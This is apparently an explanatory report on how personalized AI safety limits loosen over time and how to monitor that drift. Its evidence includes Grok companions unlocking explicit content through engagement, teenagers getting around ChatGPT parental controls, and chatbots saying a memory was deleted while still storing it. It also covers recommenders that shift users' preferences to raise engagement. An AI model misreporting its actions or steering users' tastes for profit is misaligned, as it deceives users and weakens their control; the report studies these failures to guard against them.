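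An age check can loosen many limits at once. An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it through a selfie check, according to the news site TestingCatalog. Leaving turns off the sensitive-content switch and ends any link to a parent's account.

Moving an account from the adult version to the teen version seems to be harder. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and had testers write as young adolescents. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, the testers discussed puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for the software to identify a minor, because it also considers an account's age and patterns of use, but a child who gave a false birth date would have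 gone without the teen protections for that week.

Settings also tend to stay where they are. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies and found that defaults considerably affected what people chose, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. Many new adults will therefore probably leave the sensitive-content switch off after ChatGPT turns it off, whatever they would have chosen if asked. Persistence can also protect people when the default is strict, but it favors looser settings when software loosens them automatically or when someone loosens a setting for one purpose and forgets about it.

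OpenAI notes that a change to the switch may apply only to new conversations. This is true whether the user is loosening or tightening the setting, but someone who wants a disturbing scene to stop is more likely to need the change immediately.

A product may also offer a way around a restriction just as the user runs into it. Twitter, now X, put a warning over sensitive images with one button to view the image and another to change the setting. ChatGPT's tutoring mode, which is meant to guide students through a problem without solving it for them, often displays a menu that includes "Show me the answer". Common Sense Media saw this menu in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old's account. Homework help differs from violent or sexual content, but a content filter could offer the same kind of shortcut after every refusal.

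ChatGPT for Teens also has reminders that encourage restraint. When the tutoring mode was off, a reminder offering it appeared in 91% of homework tests. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 tests, compared with about 80% of tests before the launch. Because the testers followed a script, this shows that students can ignore the reminder but not how many would. Reminders to take a break were rarer. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats.

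Limits that parents set are also easy to undo. During Study Hours, ChatGPT adds a tag to the start of each message, and a teenager can leave the tutoring mode by deleting the tag once per chat. Teenagers can get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. They can also unlink their account from a parent's, although the sensitive-content switch stays on.

### Grok's companions

In July 2025, xAI launched animated characters for Grok that became more explicit as users spent more time with them. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes the company's instructions for Ani, an anime-style character, which included "be explicit and initiate" and, after a certain level of engagement, "go full Literotica", a reference to an erotic fiction website. Social Media Today also reported that users had to reach a certain relationship level to unlock sexual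 interaction.

The companions differ from a system that adapts to a user's inferred tastes. Ani's limits depended on a relationship score, so a user could unlock more explicit behavior just by talking to the character a lot, whether or not they had wanted it at first. An ordinary feed might offer stronger material to keep people watching, but Ani also made explicit content a reward that users had to keep talking to get.

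Common Sense Media tested the companions between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) reports that spending time with a character, or doing things it "likes", still raised the relationship level, and that keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for the character. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios. Full access required a paid subscription. After long conversations, even Good Rudi, a red panda that xAI offered to teenagers, replied in the voices of adult characters and with explicit content. This behavior looks more like a failed safeguard than a planned reward.

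The test results support the ratchet theory's claim that use leads to looser limits. A full ratchet also requires that the level be harder to lower than to raise, and nobody has shown that here. The tests ended on January 22, 2026, and xAI may have changed the companions since.

xAI has tightened other limits. In January 2026, after public criticism, it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the change applied to all users, including paying ones. Common Sense Media found on January 15 that it was still fairly easy to get Grok to make such images.

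### Who profits from looser limits

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and previously worked on AI policy at Meta, argues that personalized AI repeats the incentives of social media. She writes that language models are similar enough that customers can easily switch to a better one, but a company that remembers its users gives them a reason to stay. Companies also need to raise money for computing, which pressures them to profit from what they know about users, by selling products or holding their attention. She adds that social media companies still rank posts by engagement despite years of research on alternatives.

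Some later developments fit this argument. ChatGPT now shows ads to some adults, and Common Sense Media found that personalized ads can draw on a user's chats and stored memories. In *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, Bell (2026) relays a report that sexual and similar uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. If this figure is accurate, stricter limits could cost xAI a lot of business.

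OpenAI gave a general reply to this kind of criticism in an August 2025 post, saying it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to ChatGPT to do than about time spent or clicks. xAI emphasizes choice, describing Grok as willing to answer "almost any question" and giving users considerable control over its tone and persona.

The shelving of ChatGPT's adult mode is a better test than either statement, because OpenAI had financial reasons to be cautious. It wanted business customers, faced lawsuits over users' deaths and had investors who expected little profit from erotica. Bogen's argument therefore doesn't imply that every company will loosen its limits on sexual content. It makes more sense as an argument about engagement, which a company can also increase by making its chatbot warm, agreeable or always available. Commercial pressure toward explicit content is probably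 strongest for products like Grok's companions, whose paying users come largely for that content.

### Whether controls for reducing content work

Tightening also requires controls that work as labeled. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in 2022 with more than 22,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or none in the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

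| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control let through more than half of the recommendations that people had tried to stop. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't remove whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That policy is reasonable for political opinions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop seeing self-harm content.

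A 2024 study by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick was more encouraging. They trained artificial YouTube accounts on one topic and then tried different ways of removing it from the recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, cutting unwanted recommendations on the homepage by 88% on average, although nothing they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside videos. The artificial accounts pressed the button repeatedly and consistently, which may be why it worked so much better than in Mozilla's study. Real users may not press it at all, since 44% of people surveyed for the same study didn't know it existed.

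Controls for teenagers have also done poorly in tests. In 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former engineer at Meta, and several research and child-safety groups tested 47 safety tools on Instagram and found only eight fully effective. Meta said the report misrepresented its work. Common Sense Media argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

For an assistant with long-term memory, tightening may mean deleting what it has learned. Bogen reports that in her team's tests, chatbots' replies sometimes stated that a memory had been deleted, and only follow-up questions revealed that it was still stored. A reader of her essay tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and couldn't. Even successful deletion takes more work than it appears to, because users may have to remove both the memory and the conversation it came from. By contrast, an assistant can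 add a memory without any action by the user.

### Remedies and what they cost

Loosened settings could expire. Suppose people who no longer want a looser level have a 5% chance each month of getting around to changing it back. After a year, 54% would still have it. With monthly expiry, nobody would keep the looser level through neglect for more than a month, but those who still wanted it would have to renew it 12 times a year and might soon do so without thinking. Linking the looser level to a project would be less of a nuisance. Ines's app could loosen its limit for the war novel alone, so that her next detective story started at her usual level.

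A one-step reset would help people who want to go back but don't know everything that has changed. It would have to clear inferred tastes and relevant memories as well as the visible setting, because changing a setting can leave its effects in place. People who left X's algorithmic feed, for example, still followed the accounts it had led them to follow. A full reset would also delete useful information, such as a food allergy. The company could clear only the memories about sensitive content, but some would be hard to sort, like a note about Ines's war novel that records both her work and her tolerance for violence.

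British gambling rules offer a model for waiting periods. Customers can lower a spending limit immediately, but to raise one they must wait 24 hours and then confirm the change. A similar delay would suit Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, because it would give her time to remember why she set the limit. For an adult correcting a default that never fit, the delay would just be an inconvenience. Companies could mostly avoid this problem by applying the delay only to limits that users had set for themselves. Some people would still get impatient and move to an app with weaker limits.

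A less burdensome remedy is to make settings as easy to tighten as to loosen, though this makes the screen slightly more crowded for users. European data protection law already requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. In a small experiment with cookie notices, published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Button placement could have a similar effect on people's choice of content settings.

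Even when loosening and tightening a setting take the same number of taps, users aren't prompted to do both equally often. A refusal interrupts them and reminds them that there is a limit, while a scene that goes too far may just continue. To balance this, a story app could put a button beside each passage that makes the next one milder and offers to tighten the setting.

Requiring consent before software loosens an inferred limit would address changes that users never asked for. For example, ChatGPT could ask new adults whether to turn off the sensitive-content switch. But this would interrupt users more often, and each request for consent is also a suggestion to loosen. An app that asked "Would you like this to be more graphic?" in the middle of a tense scene would probably get more agreement than one that asked between stories. A consent rule is also hard to apply to memory, because the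 developer may not know that stored information has made the model more permissive.

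## When is a change in preferences a harm?

Suppose Owen reads horror stories that an app writes for him. In January he prefers about level 3 on a ten-point scale of gore, and by December he prefers level 7. He sleeps well, sees his friends and enjoys the stories. Even if the app caused the whole change, that wouldn't show that it had harmed him. People acquire tastes for whisky, opera and difficult novels, often because somebody pushed them, and many are glad they did.

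*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI trained on people's moral judgments, argues that a system should follow some changes in preference and perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. Owen may have tried a few graphic stories out of curiosity and come to admire the craft, or the app may have detected that he reads later into the night after a gory chapter and added a little more gore each week.

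### Asking Owen

The obvious way to find out whether Owen is worse off is to ask him, but his answer depends on the month.

In January he would have found the December stories revolting, but that can't be enough to make the change a harm, or every acquired taste would be one. A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can also stop them from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences will encourage those thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him the same, he will give the same answers. Gârbacea describes a gentler kind of lock-in, in which a system satisfies users' current tastes so well that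 they never meet the friction that leads people to revise them.

An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can even push them into a change they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant serves this ambition by persuading him to take up poetry. He loathes the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

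Another option is to judge the year by how Owen felt at each moment. By that standard it looks like a success, because he rated nearly every story highly. But the same standard rewarded turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it can go wrong even when all versions of a person agree. The scores below apply an abstract example by Carroll and colleagues to Owen. A graphic story puts him in a changed state, and a mild one returns him to his original one.

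| | Mild story | Graphic story |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's score in his original state | 5 | 0 |
| Owen's score in his changed state | 25 | 20 |

In both states, Owen prefers the mild story by five points. Ten mild stories earn the system 50 points. Nine graphic stories followed by a mild one earn 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. The system therefore does best by writing mostly graphic stories, which Owen never prefers, because they put him in a state where he scores everything higher.

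Real user ratings also suggest that approval in the moment is poor evidence that an exchange did someone good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, and they allow that some people may want to defer to the AI.

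*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) goes further and argues that when a system influences people's preferences, satisfying the preferences they reveal "shapes people rather than serving them". That is too strong, since a good music teacher both shapes and serves students.

By December, Owen is glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers the problem that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that after a life-changing experience, people might be happy with their choice either way. If the app had led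 Owen toward gentle ghost stories instead, he might be just as pleased.

Regret is more informative than approval, because a company whose app profits from Owen's new taste has a reason to make him content with it but no reason to make him regret it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, then came back saying "it wasn't me". Such regret isn't proof of harm, since people also regret choices they made freely.

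### Life without the app

Perhaps Owen's tastes would have reached level 5 anyway, through a friend's recommendations. The induced shift is then two levels, from 5 to 7. This measures how much the app changed him, but not whether the change was bad. Without the app, he might instead have joined a forum that took him to level 9.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They accept that comparing someone with how they would have developed without the system helps to limit manipulation. But the comparison is a poor guide when addiction, discrimination or violence has already shaped what the person wants.

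Carroll and colleagues show why measuring a change in preferences can't settle whether it was good. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she has more energy and wants the nudges to continue. The scores and the effects of each action are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule that considers only the scores and how they change can give both answers. A rule would also have to take into account what the change was or how it came about.

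### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a system should aim at when preferences can change.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks people in, or makes them miserable for an old ambition |
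| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
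| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody must choose the version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

A rule that protects one person can fail another. Initial reward keeps Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist but makes the reluctant poet miserable, and real-time reward does the opposite. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men but leave Diana sedentary.

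ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that version $\theta$ of the person would expect to give the system's behavior $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing. Every version of the person must find the system's behavior at least as good as doing nothing. Among the behaviors that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This extends Pettigrew's test, which is that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

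The rule permits some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule would restrict Owen's app much more. If he would rather have had no app in January than end up at level 7, the app may not move him to that level, however much he would enjoy it.

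Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since an AI company may profit from influencing someone's preferences in a way that a friend usually doesn't.

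### What Owen wants to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think these approaches leave out people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what the paper calls a "righteous pleasure". People also have wishes about their future tastes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

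People also care about what causes a change. Owen might be happy to acquire a taste for gore from novels he picked himself, yet object if an app cultivated the same taste to keep him subscribed. Diana's case could also differ from Bob's in their meta-preferences, if she wants to become someone who exercises and he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such wishes.

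Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender get users' consent before changing their preferences, and they cite film classification as a rough precedent. Owen's app could warn him that readers of a series often move on to more graphic stories. This is harder than rating a film's content, because the app would have to predict how a story will affect Owen. A simpler proposal is to show users the preferences the system has inferred. Owen could then tell the app that he finished a torture scene for the plot and doesn't want more like it.

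Meta-preferences are much harder to learn once the system has changed the person. If Owen says in December that he is happy to like gore, he may always have been open to it, or the app may have changed that attitude along with his taste. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they admit that a recommender could try to shift them too. Recording Owen's wishes in January would avoid this problem, but treating them as binding would bring back lock-in. The app could instead use his January answer as a reason to check with him before going further. Even checking may influence him, because people often form preferences in response to being asked, as Kanwal and Tran point out.

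Kanwal and Tran also use the word "meta-preferences", but for five constraints on the system. It should avoid creating conflict between a person's wants and values, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The person should not reject the outcome at the end, and the system's influence must stay within a budget:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

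$\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the gap at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline. $B$ limits the total of these gaps, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time. If the app's effect on Owen grows evenly from zero to two levels over 12 months, the monthly gaps add up to 13. If $B$ is 10, the app would exceed it in the eleventh month.

The budget matters because the test of whether Owen rejects the outcome relies on his final preferences, which the app may have changed. But Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget open, and the mathematics does not determine how much influence on a taste for horror is too much.

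### The autonomy reply

Owen might answer with the autonomy argument for personal settings, that his taste is none of the company's business and he doesn't need approval from the person he was in January. *Behavioral welfare economics* argues for humility in judging other people's mistakes and for respecting their decisions by default.

Appeals to what people "really" want can be used to get around that presumption. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* finds two meanings in Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves". The first covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism, while the second makes it more meaningful to say that people want the choices they are nudged toward but covers far fewer cases. An app that refused Owen's request by appealing to his deeper values would face the same objection. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that an AI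 may disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even if the substitution is well intended.

As with settings in general, the argument applies better to what Owen chooses than to what the app does without being asked. A bookseller doesn't rewrite the next chapter based on how late a customer stayed up reading the last one. Respecting Owen's decisions also means respecting a decision to limit himself, as Alice did with unhealthy food.

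### Harm to other people

Owen's consent matters most when the effects fall on him. Gârbacea argues for keeping some rules uniform by distinguishing behavior with mainly internal effects, such as a model's tone, from behavior with external effects, such as spreading misinformation. A story about invented victims mostly affects Owen. If he asks for one in which his real neighbor is tortured, and then posts it online, the neighbor has grounds to complain even though Owen consented. A thriller that includes working instructions for a poison could also harm people other than Owen.

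The neighbor's complaint would be just as valid if Owen had always liked such stories, so it doesn't matter here whether the app changed him. In one passage, Gârbacea also calls for uniform rules for content that could harm the user, but those rules need a separate justification, because the user can consent to some risks.

Indirect effects are harder to classify. If violent fiction made readers violent, Owen's taste would concern other people too. The *Grand Theft Auto V* experiment is some evidence against this, though a game isn't a story fitted to one reader. Political content more plausibly affects others, because people vote and argue based on what they read. Gârbacea also worries that if everyone's AI fits their existing beliefs, people will lose the common knowledge that public debate needs; no user can consent to that loss for everyone else.

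### What the three views could accept

People can disagree about Owen's taste in December and still agree on how an app may influence it. Those who think adaptive systems change people want limits on steering. Those who think users' own demand drives the change should expect little loss from letting Owen raise the level himself, since they think he would do it anyway. Those who support personal settings need the settings to suit the person who has them. All three groups could therefore accept that the app silently raising the level to keep Owen reading is worse than Owen raising it himself, knowing what the next level contains. They could also agree that a limit he set for himself should stay until he deliberately changes it, and that no personal setting should unlock material that harms others.

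Telling users about the influence isn't always enough. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. A user could know how Grok's companions reward time spent with them and still feel drawn to spend more. To make an informed choice, Owen must also be able to decline the stronger material without losing the stories he came for.

People who hold the three views would probably disagree again if Owen learned in December that the app had raised the level on purpose, and he didn't mind. Some would say that he is the best judge of whether it harmed him, and others that the app had caused his indifference. But they could object to what the app did without settling this, because it gave him no chance to refuse at the time.

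## How to monitor personalized safety

Owen could object to an app silently raising his level only if somebody could show that it did. Nobody can show this from usage records alone, so a company, regulator or researcher would have to measure four things: who or what changed each setting, how permissive the system is on a fixed set of requests, what users choose when everyone gets the same options, and whether the changes reverse once the system stops adapting.

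### Settings and test requests

A log of settings changes is the easiest of these to keep. Each entry should give the old level, the new level and the cause, which might be the user, a parent, an age estimate, an inference from behavior, or the company redefining what its levels allow. Suppose an app's log shows 1,000 loosenings and 400 tightenings in a month. If users made 350 of each by hand and software made the rest, the software made 650 loosenings and only 50 tightenings, which accounts for the whole imbalance. Recording what was on the screen just before each change also helps, because someone who opens a menu to raise a limit has made a more deliberate choice than someone who taps a button under a refused scene.

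The log doesn't record changes in behavior under an unchanged setting, so the system also needs a fixed set of test requests, or probes. The monitor can run these with and without memory and save neither run, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Not saving the runs matters even more with a real account, because an assistant that stored the probes might treat their requests for torture scenes as the user's own.

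Repeating the tests with and without memory at intervals separates the effect of memory from changes to the model. For example, an assistant might answer 30 of 100 sensitive requests in January, with or without memory. In June, it might answer 50 with memory and 38 without. Changes to the model would account for 8 of the 20 extra answers, and memory for the other 12.

A system can accept the same request as before but write a bloodier scene, so counting refusals isn't enough for material like gore. Some probes should be open-ended ("write the next part of the battle"), with graders scoring how severe the result is. Others should be harmless requests, to catch a system that has become too strict.

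Automatic graders make mistakes, which can hide part of a change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' grader agreed with people on about 91% of 855 test pairs. If a grader mislabels 9% of answers in each direction, a true rise of 10 percentage points will look like 8.2. Replacing the grader can also create a jump in the results even if the assistant hasn't changed, so the monitor should keep old answers and rescore them with the new grader.

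A fixed set of requests also goes out of date. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) cites evidence that simulations based on public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 predict a model's behavior less well than ones based on recent conversations. A monitor could add new requests each year while still running the old ones. Some requests should stay secret so that companies can't train their models to do well on them.

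### Why refusal rates and complaints miss a ratchet

Companies can easily track the average refusal rate, but it depends on what users ask for as well as how strict the system is. Suppose that in January users send 900 mild requests and 100 strong ones, and the system refuses 80 of the strong ones and none of the mild ones, for a refusal rate of 8%. By June, 200 of every 1,000 requests are strong and the system refuses 40% of those, so the rate is still 8%. It stays the same even though users send twice as many strong requests and the system is half as likely to refuse each one.

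Li gives an example in which this kind of shift makes the better of two models look worse. One hundred users try each model, starting with a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the newer one writes excellent drafts far more often, and users who get an excellent draft come back with a harder task. In the second round, the older model succeeds 83.3% of the time and the newer one 72.2%. The older model therefore averages 86.65% over both rounds and the newer one 81.1%, even though the newer model is at least as good on routine tasks and better on difficult ones.

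Fixed probes test every model on the same requests, while a live experiment tests each model on the requests it leads its own users to make. A monitor needs both, because a ratchet works partly by changing what users request. Li also points out that a company could improve an average by steering users toward easier prompts. Li's formal results assume that each reply depends only on the latest request, which isn't true of an assistant with long-term memory. The two comparisons still measure different things for such an assistant, but Li's condition for when they must rank models the same way might not hold.

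Complaint counts could also fall while limits loosen, and a company might read this as success. People complain when a system refuses them or shocks them, and a ratchet would make both less common over time, because each step is small and suits the user's latest taste. Users whose tastes didn't change may leave instead of complaining.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a general case that developers should test and report on whole sequences of interactions, because a system may pass every test of a single reply and still become unsafe over many sessions. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such drift is.

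### The "safe shifts" metric

Even a perfect record of how Owen's choices changed would need a baseline for comparison. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing a person's preferences under a recommender with those the person would have had under a baseline we have reason to trust. They call changes under that baseline "safe shifts".

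Their model describes each item, and each person's preferences, as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the value of the item to that person. The metric is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\text{actual}} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the person chose at step $t$, $u_t^{\text{actual}}$ is their preferences at that point, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their preferences under the baseline, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance.

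Suppose the first number in each list stands for mild horror and the second for gore. Owen picks a purely gory story, (0, 1). His actual preferences are (0.3, 0.7), so the story is worth 0.7 to him. Under the baseline, his preferences would have been (0.6, 0.4) and the story worth 0.4. The difference is 0.3, and ten such steps add up to 3.0.

The metric can miss a shift, because differences in opposite directions cancel. If Owen picks a purely mild story, (1, 0), the difference is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. A month split evenly between the two kinds of story would score zero, although his preferences are as far from the baseline as before. A monitor should therefore also compare the preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures of distance could replace theirs.

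Carroll and colleagues try two baselines for judging whether a recommender has shifted someone's preferences safely. The simpler one is the person's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. The other is how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. They call these shifts "natural", but random selection isn't neutral if most of the catalog is gore. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that the metric, which is meant to show where to look more closely, will sometimes flag harmless changes.

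A simulation tested the idea on users who each made ten choices. Users were more predictable when their preferences fell in either of two regions, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. One recommender was short-sighted and another planned ahead. A third also planned ahead but earned part of its reward for choosing items that users would have valued under the two baselines. The table shows the total value of the chosen items. The last column is the distance from the random baseline, calculated from the other two columns.

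| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Plans ahead, with baselines in its reward | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by giving people things that their counterparts under a random feed would have disliked. Adding the baselines to its reward removed over 90% of the difference. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, although Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight. The new level was about 8% below the short-sighted recommender's.

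These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer preferences from past choices and predict how they would change. A company relying on this model would have correctly identified the worse recommender but badly underestimated how much worse it was. For the recommender that planned ahead, the model's estimates imply a difference of 3.53, less than half the true 8.58.

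The method also requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices. "Preferences" here means whatever drives the next click, which may not be what someone wants in the long run. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, so it can't show how often real recommenders do this.

### A trial with 20,000 users

In a randomized trial, a control group provides the baseline, so researchers don't have to guess it. Suppose a story app randomly assigns 10,000 adults to adaptive settings, which follow their behavior, and 10,000 to frozen settings, which stay as they were on the first day unless the user changes them. Graders score the severity of stories from 0 to 100. After six months, the app also offers everyone the same neutral menu of story openings, spread evenly from mild to severe and shown in random order regardless of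 the user's history. All the numbers below are invented.

| Average severity after six months | Adaptive | Frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories people used in the app | 52 | 41 | 11 |
| Stories people chose from the neutral menu | 46 | 42 | 4 |

The adaptive group used stories that were 11 points more severe than the other group's. When both groups had the same options, the gap was 4 points. So roughly 4 of the 11 points come from what users choose, and the other 7 from what the app offered them. Without giving both groups the same options, the company couldn't tell whether it had changed users' preferences or only the stories it offered them.

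With a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the standard error of a difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$20\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.28$$

The 95% margin of error is therefore about 0.55 points, and the shift in choices is probably between 3.4 and 4.6. The division into 4 and 7 is less certain than that margin implies, because the two parts may interact. Someone whose taste has shifted may also accept more of the stronger stories the app offers. Choosing from a menu once is different from reading every night, so the researchers should repeat the menu and ask people whether they want more stories like the ones they picked.

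People who quit could distort the result more than chance does. Suppose 1,000 members of the frozen group leave because they find the app too tame, and they would have averaged 60 on the menu. The remaining 9,000 average 42, but the full group would have averaged 43.8, so the researchers would measure a shift of 4 points when the true shift is 2.2. They should therefore pay people to complete the menu even after leaving.

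A comparison group is essential because preferences also change for reasons unrelated to an app. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about everyday preferences, on things like food, work and risk, that a planned event in their lives might affect. After 17.5% of the events, at least two of the six preferences tied to the event had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Researchers who only compared one group before and after it used the software would mistake such changes for effects of the software.

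*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar comparison for another kind of preference. In the 28-day study, researchers assigned people to talk with an AI about personal topics, impersonal topics, or anything they liked. Before and after, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The share preferring an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the group with free choice of topic, but barely changed in the impersonal group (20.2% to 19.0%). So a month is long enough to measure a shift of this kind.

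A longer trial doesn't always give a more precise answer. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how strongly users react to the system by how strongly the system reacts to users. If the product is below 1, estimates become more precise as the conversation continues. If it is above 1, small chance differences early on grow with every exchange, and the variance of the estimates grows exponentially. A strong ratchet would have a product above 1. Recruiting more users is therefore the safer way to gain precision, and the researchers should check whether the standard deviation stays near 20.

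### The people an average hides

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and shift by 30 points, and nobody else changes. The average shift is 0.6 points, which a company could easily dismiss. But among the 200 susceptible people in each group, the standard error is 2 points, so a 30-point shift would be easy to detect.

Researchers should choose which subgroups to examine before the trial, using facts recorded at the start, such as age, initial setting, hours of use and any limit the user has asked for. Choosing them afterward makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, an average of one will look significant by chance even if the app affects nobody.

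### Testing whether the change reverses

The results so far would show an induced shift but not a ratchet, because nothing has yet tested whether the shift wears off. For the next six months, the researchers could split the adaptive group at random, leaving 4,000 people on adaptive settings and returning 6,000 to their original settings. For 3,000 of those returned, they would also clear what the app had inferred about their taste for violence. The frozen group would stay as it was.

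Suppose that after six months the 3,000 people with the full reset choose 45 on the menu and the frozen group still chooses 42. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 3, with a standard error of about 0.4. Users' tastes moved 4 points in six months but have moved back only 1 point in the same time, and a ratchet requires this asymmetry. If the reset group returned to 42, that would count against a ratchet in users' tastes. A check after three months would also help, since a gap of 2 points then would mean that people were moving back as fast as they had moved away.

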